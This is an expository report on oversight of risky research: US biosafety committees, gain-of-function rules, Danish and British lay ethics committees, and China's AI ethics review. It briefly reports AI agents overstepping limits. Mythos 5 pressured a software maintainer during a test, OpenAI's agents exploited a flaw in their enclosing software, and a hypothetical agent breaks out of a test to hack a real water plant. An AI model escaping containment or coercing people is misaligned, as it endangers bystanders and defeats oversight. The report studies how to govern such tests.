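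Under the current guidelines, work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material triggers review, and the type of experiment determines who must approve it. Jordan gives these examples:

| Experiment | What the researchers need |
|---|---|
| Making a microbe resistant to a drug used to control the disease it causes | Approval from the IBC and the NIH director |
| Cloning an extremely potent toxin | IBC approval, with NIH reviewing the containment |
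| Testing modified microbes on whole animals at the second containment level or above | IBC approval before starting |
| Breeding modified rodents that need only the lowest containment | Notice to the IBC when they start |
| Buying modified rodents | Nothing |

Biologists use two scales to decide how to contain an organism. Risk groups, from 1 to 4, describe how dangerous it is to people. Biosafety levels, also from 1 to 4, describe the laboratory's equipment and procedures. A group 3 organism often belongs in a level 3 laboratory, but scientists may be able to study a weakened strain at level 2. An experiment that sprays the organism into the air may need stronger precautions. The committee therefore has to consider both the organism and the planned experiment.

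Institutions must follow the guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, not by statute. The condition is broader than the Common Rule, because an institution that takes any NIH money must apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA research, including privately funded projects. A company that takes no NIH money does not have to follow them unless local law requires it, as in Cambridge.

There is little evidence on whether IBCs prevent accidents. The absence of a known disaster might mean that the committees have worked, or that most recombinant DNA research was never very dangerous. In 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* sent a survey to 1,096 biosafety professionals and IBC contacts, asking them to rate effectiveness on a five-point scale, and about half responded. These ratings are the opinions of people who help to run the system. Outsiders have also had little information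 with which to judge the committees. NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of IBC meetings only since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH began publishing the names of all IBC members at the same time.

### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH's draft would extend review from genetically modified material to natural organisms that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. It would also reduce the work of reviewing low-risk projects by letting a single IBC member approve them, which the current rules forbid (NIH, 2026). Community representatives might then learn of such a project only after it was approved.

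Several of the draft's other provisions address problems that arose in the AI tests of 2026. Approvals would last at most three years, and researchers would need a new review before making any change that could affect safety. If an organism was too new to have a risk group or a recommended containment level, the IBC could not approve the work until NIH had set one. An equivalent rule for AI would have stopped AISI from reusing for Mythos 5 the decision about internet access it had made for weaker models.

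Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they became aware of them, and later publish a report. In the two most secure kinds of laboratory, these incidents would include equipment failures in which the backup had worked. OpenAI, by comparison, took at least ten weeks to disclose its GitHub incident. Institutions could also report near misses confidentially to a new national centre, and NIH could not use those reports to punish them unless somebody had been infected or something had escaped.

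According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), the campaign group Biosafety Now had asked NIH for a universal policy, enacted in law. The draft is neither universal nor statutory, since NIH would still enforce it through funding. Comments closed on 19 October. NIH planned to publish a final version in the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026), but does not appear to have done so as of early December.

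### Review of dangerous pathogen research

A separate federal policy covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. NIH began terminating or suspending such research after an executive order in May 2025. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published a permanent policy, which replaces its earlier rules on such work and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines, and that could also significantly harm society.

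A scientist applying for federal money must first state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the institution's own review entity helps the scientist weigh the risks and benefits and plan safeguards. A single federal review body then checks that the project will not meet the definition, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work falls outside the definition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

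The public has a smaller role here than on an IBC. The institution's review entity needs at least five members, all with life sciences expertise, and the policy merely encourages institutions to add people from the local community. The federal body consists of officials and specialists, including some in ethics. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but it is independent only of the laboratory, because the government agencies that fund the research set it up.

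Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. Even some who wanted tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Other experts warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, though agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

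The policy has two limits that matter for AI. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, so stopping all American research of this kind would require a statute. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, even if a scientist uses software to design a new pathogen, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A federally funded team could therefore test how well a model designs viruses without breaching the ban, but the policy would apply if the team proposed to make one.

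### Jordan's AI research review committee

In 2019, Jordan, then a professor of public administration at Virginia Tech, proposed that AI research should have its own review committees. Jordan borrowed a short statement of principles and a public register of projects from IRBs, and a role for technical specialists, like that of veterinarians, from the committees that review animal experiments. But Jordan thought the IBC was probably the best model, because it deals with the most uncertain science.

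Each local committee would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one unaffiliated member from the community. As AI became more capable, another member would be added to speak on behalf of the AI. The committee would consider a specific project's risk of harm, but not debate the overall value of AI research. It would refer the riskiest projects to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise.

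Jordan sorts AI systems into four risk groups. A game that adapts to its player belongs in group 1, autocorrect in group 2, a machine that forms emotional bonds with people in group 3, and a superintelligence that could escape human control in group 4. The group and the setting help determine the level of review. Releasing a self-replicating group 3 system into a poorly controlled network, for example, would require local review and federal advice.

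The proposal was early to treat network access as a hazard. Its risk groups are less useful now, because they depend heavily on whether a system might weaken people's abilities or sense of self, and a hacking agent does not clearly belong in any of them. Jordan would also exempt buying a commercially available AI system to study its characteristics. Read literally, that exemption would cover a team that bought access to a public model and tested how well it could break into computers.

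### Neighbours and the internet

Cambridge could hold hearings because it knew who was at risk. The laboratory was in the city, and so were the technicians, the children at the daycare centre and the people living above the sewers. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured could have lived anywhere, and nobody could have invited them to a hearing beforehand because AISI didn't know the agent would choose that project. There was also no city council with power over both the test and the people it affected.

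The contrast is only partial, because germs can also spread far from a laboratory. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, told the Boston Phoenix that "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". But an escaped organism would probably have infected somebody nearby first, which gave Cambridge residents a special claim to be heard. An AI test with internet access has no equivalent group. A committee could still seat somebody who maintains open-source software or runs a small company's computers, but that person would represent a type of bystander rather than a local community they could report back to.

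Containing an AI model also differs from containing bacteria because a model can look for a way out. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in the software that enclosed them. Biologists could make their experiments safer by using weak bacteria, because they were interested in the inserted genes and did not need a hardy host. Evaluators cannot weaken the model without spoiling the test, so they must rely on containment and on someone monitoring it.

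## Denmark and Britain: reserved seats for lay members

Cambridge asked a group of residents about one kind of research, while Denmark and Britain have permanent committees on which lay people review health research. Danish law gives lay members most of the seats on the regional committees and, in effect, a veto. British regulations used to reserve a third of the seats for them, but since April 2026 have guaranteed only one lay member at a meeting. Studies, most of them of American boards, suggest that lay members' influence depends on much more than the number of seats they hold.

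### Denmark's lay majority

Denmark's elected regional councils set up the country's regional research ethics committees. The rules are in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om videnskabsetisk behandling af sundhedsvidenskabelige forskningsprojekter og sundhedsdatavidenskabelige forskningsprojekter*, the act as consolidated in November 2024. A committee normally has seven members, three of whom are active in health research. If the workload is heavy, the council can choose nine members, including four researchers, or 11, including five. In each case, lay members outnumber researchers by one.

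A lay member must have no education in health science and no current ties to the health professions. A physicist or a software engineer can be a lay member, but a retired surgeon cannot, because surgeons are educated in health science.

The council appoints all the members for four years, matching its own term, and can reappoint them twice. Research bodies nominate the researchers, but the act doesn't say who nominates lay members, so the council has a fairly free choice. It could even appoint its own politicians, because the act has no ban on politicians for the regional committees. On the national committee, it bars eight of the 13 members from sitting in parliament or on a regional or municipal council. Councillors answer to voters, which few lay members anywhere do, but the regions also run the public hospitals, where much of the research takes place.

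Each committee in Region Hovedstaden, which includes Copenhagen, has 11 members, six of them lay. The region tells prospective lay members that they will help represent research participants' interests and so maintain public trust in research. It says they will also judge whether a project's risks and discomforts are acceptable and whether participants will understand the information they receive. The same person may not be good at all of these quite different jobs.

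### How a Danish committee votes

A Danish committee votes only if its members cannot agree. In a vote, a regional committee can approve a project only if a majority of its lay members, a majority of its researchers and the chair all vote in favour.

On an 11-member committee where everybody votes, approval therefore takes at least four of the six lay members and three of the five researchers. If all five researchers but only three lay members are in favour, the project is rejected despite an eight-to-three majority. Three researchers can also block a project by voting against it. The double majority protects lay members better than their extra seat does, because without it the five researchers would need only one lay member's vote. In the United States, an IRB can approve a study over the objection of its only nonscientist.

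The chair has more power than any other member. The committee elects one of its researchers as chair and one of its lay members as vice-chair, who takes over when the chair is absent. Since the majority must include the chair, the chair can block a project alone, which no ordinary lay member can do.

If a regional committee refuses a project, the researcher and the sponsor (the person or organisation responsible for starting, managing or funding it) have 30 days to appeal jointly to the national committee, which considers the project afresh. Anyone else who is legally a party to the case can also appeal, but an outsider who only objects to the project probably cannot. Before the regional committee decides, a third or more of its members can refer the project to the national committee themselves. They must include some members from each group, so lay members cannot do this alone.

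The lay veto does not apply on appeal to the national committee. The health minister appoints this committee, including five members nominated by the regions. The act requires a broad mixture of researchers and lay people but does not guarantee a lay majority, and the double majority applies only to regional committees. Three lay members in Copenhagen could therefore block a project, and the national committee could then approve it even if most of its own lay members were opposed. Applicants need some protection from unreasonable committees, but the appeal weakens the lay members' position just when they have disagreed with the experts.

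A Danish committee can enforce its decisions, unlike the Zurich committee. Anyone who starts a covered project without permission, or breaks the conditions of approval, can be fined or imprisoned for up to four months. For projects other than drug trials, the committee that supervises the work can demand documents, enter laboratories without a court order and halt the project. It normally has 60 days to decide on an application, and researchers need its permission again for any substantial change.

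### Changes to the Danish system

Separate medical committees review drug trials in Denmark. A 2025 draft bill would give each of them an additional member with expertise in a field such as AI, statistics, data ethics or philosophy, according to *Høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov om videnskabsetisk behandling* (2025), a response from Lif, the drug industry's association. Lif supports the idea and wants the regional committees to have similar expertise. An AI researcher with no health training would meet the act's definition of a lay member while serving on such a committee as an expert.

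The bill would also let a sub-committee, a chair or a secretariat decide on projects with little or no risk. Lif likes this too, because it could speed up approvals, but asks for a clearer definition of low risk. Under the current act, a committee's chair and vice-chair can make some decisions together after telling the other members. On a regional committee, one of the two is a researcher and the other is a lay member. If a chair or a secretariat could decide alone, a project might go ahead without any lay person considering it. Statsministeriet, the prime minister's office, scheduled the bill for the second half of February 2026.

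An earlier reform, Retsinformation's *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven*, amended the ethics act in 2025 to change what happens after approval. In a speech published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the minister said the reform would cut bureaucracy by requiring researchers to report only incidents that really affect a trial's safety. NIH's draft biosafety policy would do nearly the opposite in the most secure laboratories.

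### Britain's one-third rule and its replacement

Until 2026, British law allowed an ethics committee up to 18 members and required at least a third of them to be lay. The requirement was in *Additional Provisions Relating to Ethics Committees* (2015), part of the regulations on clinical trials of medicines. Nobody could be a lay member if their work involved providing medical, dental or nursing care or conducting clinical research.

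At least half of the lay members also had to be "lay plus", the health service's term for people who had never been healthcare professionals or been involved in clinical research, except as a subject. This rule kept a committee from filling all its lay seats with retired doctors and nurses. A retired nurse could be an ordinary lay member but not a lay plus member, while a bus driver who had once taken part in a drug trial could be either. A full committee of 18 needed at least six lay members, three of them lay plus.

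*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), which took effect on 28 April 2026, require an ethics committee to have at least five members, including a chair, who together can assess the science, medicine and ethics of a trial. The committee must consider every application at a full meeting with at least five members present, including a lay member. The regulations do not reserve one-third of seats for lay members or set stricter requirements for any class of application.

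| | Denmark's regional committees | Britain before April 2026 | Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Usually 7, 9 or 11 | Up to 18 | At least 5 |
| Lay members | A majority of one | At least a third | At least one |
| Stricter class of lay member | None | At least half of the lay members | None |
| Can a retired doctor be lay? | No | Yes, but not lay plus | No |
| Must lay members approve a project separately? | Yes, if it goes to a vote | No | No |

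The Health Research Authority (HRA), which appoints the committees in England, says the committees will continue to meet international standards and that the change will not reduce the quality of reviews. HRA still intends to arrange meetings of at least seven members, the former minimum attendance, and expects little effect on existing committees. Its *People like you review health and social care research studies* reports over 900 committee members, more than 280 of them lay. That is about 31%, close to the old minimum share. The practice may therefore continue, but a future authority short of volunteers or time could lawfully let the share fall much further.

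### Who counts as lay in Britain

The new regulations define a lay member as someone with no formal qualification related to clinical research or healthcare and no professional experience in either field. This is stricter than the old basic definition because it excludes people who have retired from those fields.

The HRA nevertheless interprets it fairly generously. Its examples of possible lay members include vets, lawyers, chaplains, academic ethicists, people with science degrees, healthcare assistants, and managers at drug companies who are not involved in carrying out research. A drug company's payroll manager may know no more about clinical trials than a bus driver, but works in an industry that depends on getting trials approved.

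Separate conflict-of-interest rules deal with part of this problem. Members must declare their interests every year, and a member with an interest in a study may have to leave while the others discuss it. The payroll manager would presumably have to leave if the employer's own trial came up. A general sympathy with the industry would be harder to detect, and the definition of "lay" does not exclude people who have it.

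### Statute and policy in Britain

The new regulations apply only to committees that review trials of medicines. For other health research, such as a study of a new kind of physiotherapy, the membership rules come from the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which sets the same minimum attendance of five, including the chair and at least one lay member. The Care Act 2014 requires the HRA to publish this policy and monitor whether committees follow it, so the policy also has a statutory basis. But the HRA and the devolved governments can write the policy themselves, whereas both Houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations. Scottish committees that review drug trials involving adults who lack mental capacity follow a third set of rules, under an act from 2000.

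The policy describes lay members more loosely, as people "who are not professionally involved in research." On its own, this definition would admit a practising nurse who does no research, though the HRA's guidance would classify the nurse as a healthcare member. The policy also allows a sub-committee to review a proposal that raises no material ethical issues, and leaves the procedure to a separate manual. The regulations, by contrast, require a lay person to be present whenever a committee considers a drug trial application.

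Policy sets many of the practical conditions for lay members. The authorities advertise for members, who serve for up to five years and can stay for a second term. After ten years they must move to a different committee. Each committee holds ten full meetings a year. Members are volunteers who can claim for travel and care arrangements but not for lost earnings. A self-employed plumber therefore loses a day's income, while a researcher's employer may well treat committee work as part of the job.

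Still, the public authority chooses the members, and applicants pay no fee. This largely solves the problem of the librarian whom a company selects and pays by the meeting, because a British lay member who votes against a drug company's trial does not risk losing a fee.

The policy also tells committees to put research participants' interests first, although they should consider how researchers protect the general public. Committees must take what applicants tell them on trust. A lay member can ask whether a test is safe, but the committee will not investigate whether the answer is true.

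### Australia and the European Union

The 2023 version of Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* requires a committee of at least eight people. Two of them must bring a broader community or consumer perspective and have no paid affiliation with the institution. The European Union's 2014 regulation on clinical trials requires at least one layperson to take part in assessing each application.

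### How much lay members say, and about what

The best-known studies looked at the nonscientists and unaffiliated members of American IRBs. For *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded board meetings at leading academic medical centres and interviewed members. The community members participated less than the other members in discussions of studies.

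Inexperience or shyness may not be the main reason lay members say little. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Candilis, Lidz and colleagues analysed meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most NIH funding. The chair and the members assigned to review a study did most of the talking about it. The others said little, and many of them must have been scientists, because scientists hold most of the seats. If members speak mainly about studies they are assigned, asking a lay member to read a study closely and present it to the board would probably achieve more than adding another lay seat.

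When outside members do contribute, they often concentrate on consent forms. Sengupta and Lo (2003) interviewed 32 such members at academic medical centres for *The Roles and Experiences of Nonaffiliated and Non-Scientist Members of Institutional Review Boards*. The members commonly saw work on these forms as their main job. Klitzman (2012) reported something similar in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, from 46 interviews with board chairs, administrators and members. A person without medical training is well placed to notice that a form says "myocardial infarction" where it could say "heart attack".

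This is useful work, but American boards have not been very successful at it. In a 2003 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati examined the sample consent-form wording that boards at American medical schools published on their websites. Sixty-one of the schools had set a specific readability standard. Only 8% of those schools met their own standard, and their sample texts were on average 2.8 school grades harder to read than it allowed. The study did not measure what lay members contributed, and the forms might have been worse without them, but having lay members on the boards was evidently not enough to produce readable forms.

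A lay member who spends the meeting improving the form's wording may never ask whether the study should take place. By the time researchers write the form, they have usually decided what they will do to people and why.

### Whether they change decisions

None of these studies shows how often an outside member changes whether a board approves a project. Interviews can show that members remember making a difference, and recordings can show that a board changed a form after someone complained. Neither shows what the board would have decided without that person, since a scientist might have raised the same point later.

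A better experiment would give the same applications to similar committees, some with lay members and some without. In a similar study, Plous and Herzog had a second committee review each animal experiment, and the committees often disagreed. An experiment on lay members would therefore need many committees, because with only a few, the ordinary inconsistency between them could easily hide any effect of the lay members.

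Denmark could use regional committees' records to find out how often lay members alone have blocked a project, because each committee must count the votes of lay members and researchers separately. The act requires the committees to publish an annual report explaining the outcomes of important cases, but the report need not include a count of votes by group. Even that count would miss any project that researchers had made safer because they expected lay members to object.

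### Intimidation and the experts' outlook

Most of the people Sengupta and Lo interviewed were positive about serving on a board, but many described bad experiences, such as scientists treating them with disrespect or making them feel intimidated, and many wanted more training. Klitzman's interviewees also said outside members could find the science hard to follow and feel less powerful than the researchers around them. A study of 32 people cannot establish how common this is across thousands of boards. Such samples may also miss people who resigned in frustration, which would make the findings too favourable.

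A shopkeeper who doesn't know what a "pharmacokinetic endpoint" is has to interrupt a room of professors to ask, and may soon have to interrupt again. The Cambridge residents could ask questions more easily because they ran their own hearings and the scientists were there to answer.

Training would help lay members with the vocabulary, but it could also make them think more like the experts. After eight years of meetings, the shopkeeper might find a 20-page consent form perfectly normal. The American studies offer little evidence about this, because none followed the same members from their first meeting to their last. A Danish member can serve for 12 years. Britain's limit is ten years, but this is weak protection because a member can move straight to another committee and keep the same habits.

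In a British study of how people see the role, Hapeshi (2015) used a Q-sort, in which participants rank a set of statements and the researcher looks for groups of people who rank them in similar ways. One of the resulting viewpoints was that lay members are part of the committee's team, and another was that they are skilled and not representative. Being part of the team might mean that the professionals listen to lay members, or that the lay members have stopped behaving like outsiders. If lay members are not representative, it is difficult to justify their seats by saying that they speak for the public.

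Humphreys (2012), in *The Work of Phase I Ethics Committees*, examined why members are often unclear about their roles, a problem noted in earlier research. The study looked at independent committees that reviewed only early drug trials on healthy volunteers. If the difference between lay and expert roles needs explaining even on committees with such a narrow job, it is unlikely to be obvious on a committee that reviews many kinds of research, including surveys and surgery.

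### Solomon's criticism of the reasons for lay seats

In *Too Many Rationales, Not Enough Reason* (2016), Stephanie Solomon argues that people defend lay seats for several reasons, which imply conflicting answers about who should fill the seats and what those members should do. Solomon calls for a closer examination of the goals of lay membership. Region Hovedstaden's description of the job illustrates the problem, since the same six people are expected to represent participants, maintain public trust, weigh risks and check that documents are clear.

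The table sets out five common reasons for having lay or outside members, and what the studies above can contribute to each.

| Purpose of the seat | Who would suit it | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| To speak for research participants | Somebody who has been in a similar study | How some members see their role, but not whether participants agree with them |
| To represent the community | A resident who answers to other residents | Confusion about whom members represent |
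| To make sure that participants can understand the study | Somebody without scientific training | A lot of work on consent forms, many of which remain hard to read |
| To stop an institution from favouring its own research | An outsider, possibly an expert, who can safely vote no | Some reports of intimidation, but no measure of changed decisions |
| To maintain public trust | Somebody the public regards as honest and independent | Almost nothing |

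Some of these purposes conflict. A retired professor from another university might be very good at noticing that a hospital has played down a risk, but bad at judging whether a teenager will understand the consent form. A patient who has been in six trials can describe what participants go through, but may badly want the next one to go ahead. A shopkeeper trained in statistics could challenge a weak study more easily, but would find it harder to read the consent form as a newcomer would.

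A defender of lay seats could answer that one person can serve several purposes reasonably well, and that a committee can have more than one lay member. Denmark's six could include a former patient, a teacher and an accountant. This answer is good for a large committee but much weaker for a British committee that meets with five people, because its one lay member has to serve every purpose alone.

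The best evidence is on whether lay members help participants understand a study, and even that is mostly about what members work on. There is much less evidence on whether they restrain an institution that wants its own research approved, which is the strongest reason for giving them a veto. The Danish double majority suits that purpose well, because researchers still need the votes of lay members who say little. But a lay member who cannot follow the science may vote with whoever sounds most confident.

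## China: compulsory ethics review of AI research

The Danish and British committees review health research, so they would rarely review a test of an AI agent. China requires ethics review of AI research that may pose ethical risks, whether or not it has human participants and whoever funds it. But organisations there normally review their own projects, and no committee has to include a lay member.

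### Two sets of rules

China issued general rules on ethics review in 2023 and more detailed rules for AI in 2026. Ethics review had previously concentrated on medicine and the life sciences. 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) explain in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a guide by the law firm Han Kun, that earlier policies on general research ethics gave few practical instructions.

The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the general rules, the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), in September 2023, and they took effect that December. The ten bodies included the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The official text is 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics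 Reviews* (2025).

The AI rules are the Measures for the Ethics Review and Service of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology (Trial). GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reproduces their covering notice in machine translation. The notice is dated 20 March 2026, but the government made it public on 2 April, so some summaries give an April date. The measures took effect on the day of issue. Ten bodies signed the notice: the ministries of industry and information technology, education, science and technology, and agriculture; the national planning commission; the health commission; the central bank; the internet regulator; the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and the China Association for Science and Technology. The full text also appears in 中国科学院物理研究所's *清风物语* (2026), an anti-corruption newsletter for staff of the academy's Institute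 of Physics.

Both sets of measures are notices from ministries and other central bodies, not acts of the legislature. Both impose duties, although Xinhua, in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), described the AI measures as a "trial guideline". They cite as their basis the Science and Technology Progress Law, which the legislature passed and which itself requires research organisations and companies to carry out ethics reviews. Chinese AI regulation often takes this form, and 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe a series of ministerial rules and lesser documents under a few broad laws. The review is therefore compulsory, but the ministries can change most of the details without asking the legislature.

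### Which organisations and projects need review

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are each responsible for reviewing their own work. Under the 2023 measures, an organisation that works on AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures do not define. The AI measures refer back to this condition, so a company that writes software for sorting warehouse stock may not need a committee. However, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation of the AI measures, reports that every company developing AI must have one.

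An organisation without a committee must still get a review if the rules cover its project. It can apply to an AI ethics review and service centre, which a provincial authority or a ministry may set up within an existing organisation. A company whose committee lacks the necessary expertise must apply to one of these centres, as must a researcher with no employer.

The AI measures cover AI research, development and other activities in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The 2023 measures also cover any research that tests, surveys or observes people. An uplift study with paid volunteers would therefore need review in China even if a company funded it, unlike in the United States.

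### From application to decision

The person in charge of a project applies to the committee or the service centre. The application has three main parts:

- a plan, which covers the project's aims, staff and funding, the algorithms, the sources of data, the methods of testing, and the expected products and users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them, preventing harm and responding to an emergency
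- a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity

The committee then chooses a procedure. Projects on a government list also need a second review by outside experts.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days after the committee accepts the application |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes to an approved plan, or routine follow-up | Two or more members whom the chair selects | 30 days |
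| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, under its own emergency rules | 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first review of a listed project |
| Second review | Listed projects that have passed the first review | A panel of at least five outside experts | A further 30 days |

A committee can approve a project, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. Members using the simplified procedure cannot refuse a project themselves, so it goes to a full meeting if they oppose it, have doubts or disagree with each other. The 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

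An applicant who objects to a decision can appeal within three working days, but only to the body that made it. If the reasons are good enough, that body must decide again within seven working days. In Denmark, a researcher can appeal to a different committee.

The AI measures list six subjects for the committee to concentrate on: human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under controllability, the committee considers whether the system can cope with open environments and extreme situations, whether users can intervene, and whether the researchers have plans for continuous monitoring. Under traceability, it checks that the researchers will keep adequate logs. AISI's unmonitored runs showed why these are good questions to ask about a test of an AI agent.

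After approval, the person in charge of the project must promptly report any change in its ethical risks. The committee also reviews the project again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it. A much more capable model would probably count as a change in risk, but the measures do not mention new models. The researchers would have to recognise the change themselves, which AISI was slow to do with Mythos 5.

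### The second review by outside experts

The list attached to the AI measures has three kinds of project:

1. Developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Developing algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes.
3. Developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

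All three come from the seven-item list attached to the 2023 measures. The other four items on that list concern biology and brain implants. AI agents became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, but the new list has no item on hacking, weapons or models that copy themselves. The ministries can add such an item without rewriting the measures.

A company with a listed project first gets its own committee's approval and then applies to the provincial authority. Companies owned by the central government, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry instead. The panel that reviews the application consists of scientists in the field and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee can sit on the panel, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree on its opinion. The original committee makes the final decision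 but must base it on the panel's opinion. The committee then reviews the project at least every six months. The two stages of approval can take about two months, or longer if the committee extends its deadline.

Many of the best-known AI products may be exempt from the second review. The measures waive it for projects in generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media if the government already requires the company to register or get approval, and if that process covers compliance with ethical requirements. The industry ministry's explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (工业和信息化部, 2026), presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

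That is reasonable only if the other process examines the same risks. In December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry warned that registration is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is safe, according to 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Registration also applies to services for the public, so an official checking a chatbot's answers might never hear about a hacking test that the company ran months earlier.

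### Who sits on a committee

The AI measures take most of their membership rules from the 2023 measures. Together, the two sets of rules require:

- at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs
- experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law
- members of different sexes
- members from outside the organisation, with no minimum number
- in China's ethnic autonomous areas, members who know local conditions

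Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed, with no stated limit on the number of terms. The quorum is five and must include members from the different fields of expertise. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives five as the typical minimum size of a committee rather than the quorum. The AI measures do not clearly require an outside member to attend, so a company's employees could perhaps meet alone.

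A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. At a meeting of five, four must therefore agree, so a single outside member cannot block a project, but any two members voting against it can.

No rule requires a lay member. The 2023 measures describe the committee as consisting of experts, so a non-expert might not be eligible. The lawyer and the ethicist might count as lay on a British committee, but their seats exist for their expertise. For health research, 国家卫生健康委's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023) requires institutions to choose committee members from among both experts and members of the public from outside the institution. The bodies that wrote the AI measures did not use this existing Chinese model for including the public.

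### A hacking test on a copy of a water plant

Neither set of measures mentions dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose engineers at a company in Hangzhou run the water-plant test, which American IRBs would not review, on their new agent. The agent tries to hack isolated copies of the plant's control software.

The AI measures apply to "scientific research, technological development, and other activities" that may pose certain risks. The test is an AI activity, and it probably falls within the scope because someone who learned the agent's methods could use them on a real plant, which would threaten public order and health. The company could reply that attacking an isolated copy endangers nobody, but the word "may" sets a low threshold. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a report by the state research institute 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, lists loss of control as one of five kinds of ethical risk from AI. This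 supports a broad reading, though the report has no legal force.

The company could still avoid a separate review. The application must describe the project's testing methods, which suggests that the drafters saw testing as one step in developing a system. If the committee had approved the agent's development in January, the company could argue that the approval covered a hacking test in June. The January application might have said only that the engineers would "assess security", and since the researchers carry out the first risk assessment, the committee might never learn that this meant a hacking test.

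The second review probably would not apply. The agent is highly autonomous and a water plant is a setting with safety risks, but the third item on the list concerns systems developed for use in such settings, and the company is not building an agent to run waterworks. A chatbot that could help people organise a protest fits the current list more easily than this agent does, even though the agent could cut off a city's water. The case for a second review would be much stronger if the company were building an agent to run waterworks, or planned to sell this one to guard their computers.

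If the committee did review the test, it could consider people whom an American IRB would have to leave out. It must decide whether the project's risks are reasonable given its benefits, and nothing limits it to risks to participants or requires it to ignore long-range effects. The general application form in the 2023 measures also covers how the researchers will publish their results. The committee could therefore ask the company to publish the agent's success rate but not the prompts that worked best.

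If the engineers left the internet connection on by mistake and the agent broke into a real plant in Peru, the AI measures would apply because the test took place in China. They would not apply to an American company whose agent broke into a Chinese plant from California. The 2023 measures forbid an organisation from going beyond what its committee has approved, but it is unclear whether an agent's unauthorised action counts as the organisation's own. The Peruvian plant's owners could still complain, because any organisation or individual may report a breach to the company or the authorities.

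Chinese officials are aware of this danger. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published by The Standard (2026), quotes no plan to use ethics committees against it. In May 2026, the government told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and it has begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. The main tools are duties on developers, technical standards, security assessments and outside testing. A Chinese company might therefore face tighter controls on a hacking test from its security regulator than from its ethics committee.

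### Registration and penalties

An organisation must register its ethics committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, with details of its members, charter and working rules. It must also register each listed project within 30 days of approval, and report on the previous year's work by 31 March. The platform was running by January 2024, when 上海市科学技术委员会, in *关于开展科技伦理管理信息登记的通知* (2024), told organisations in Shanghai to use it.

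Breaches of the 2023 measures include obtaining approval with false information, starting a project without approval, and obstructing a review. The organisation involved is mainly responsible for investigating. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, a higher authority investigates instead. If a company has no higher authority, the provincial science department does so.

Neither set of measures specifies any fines. The AI measures refer to the penalties in four existing laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and science and technology. A company that secretly collected people's medical records for a test would probably break at least one of the first three. If it skipped the ethics review for a hacking test on its own computers, the science and technology law would be the most obvious basis for a penalty, but the measures do not set its severity.

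### The system in practice

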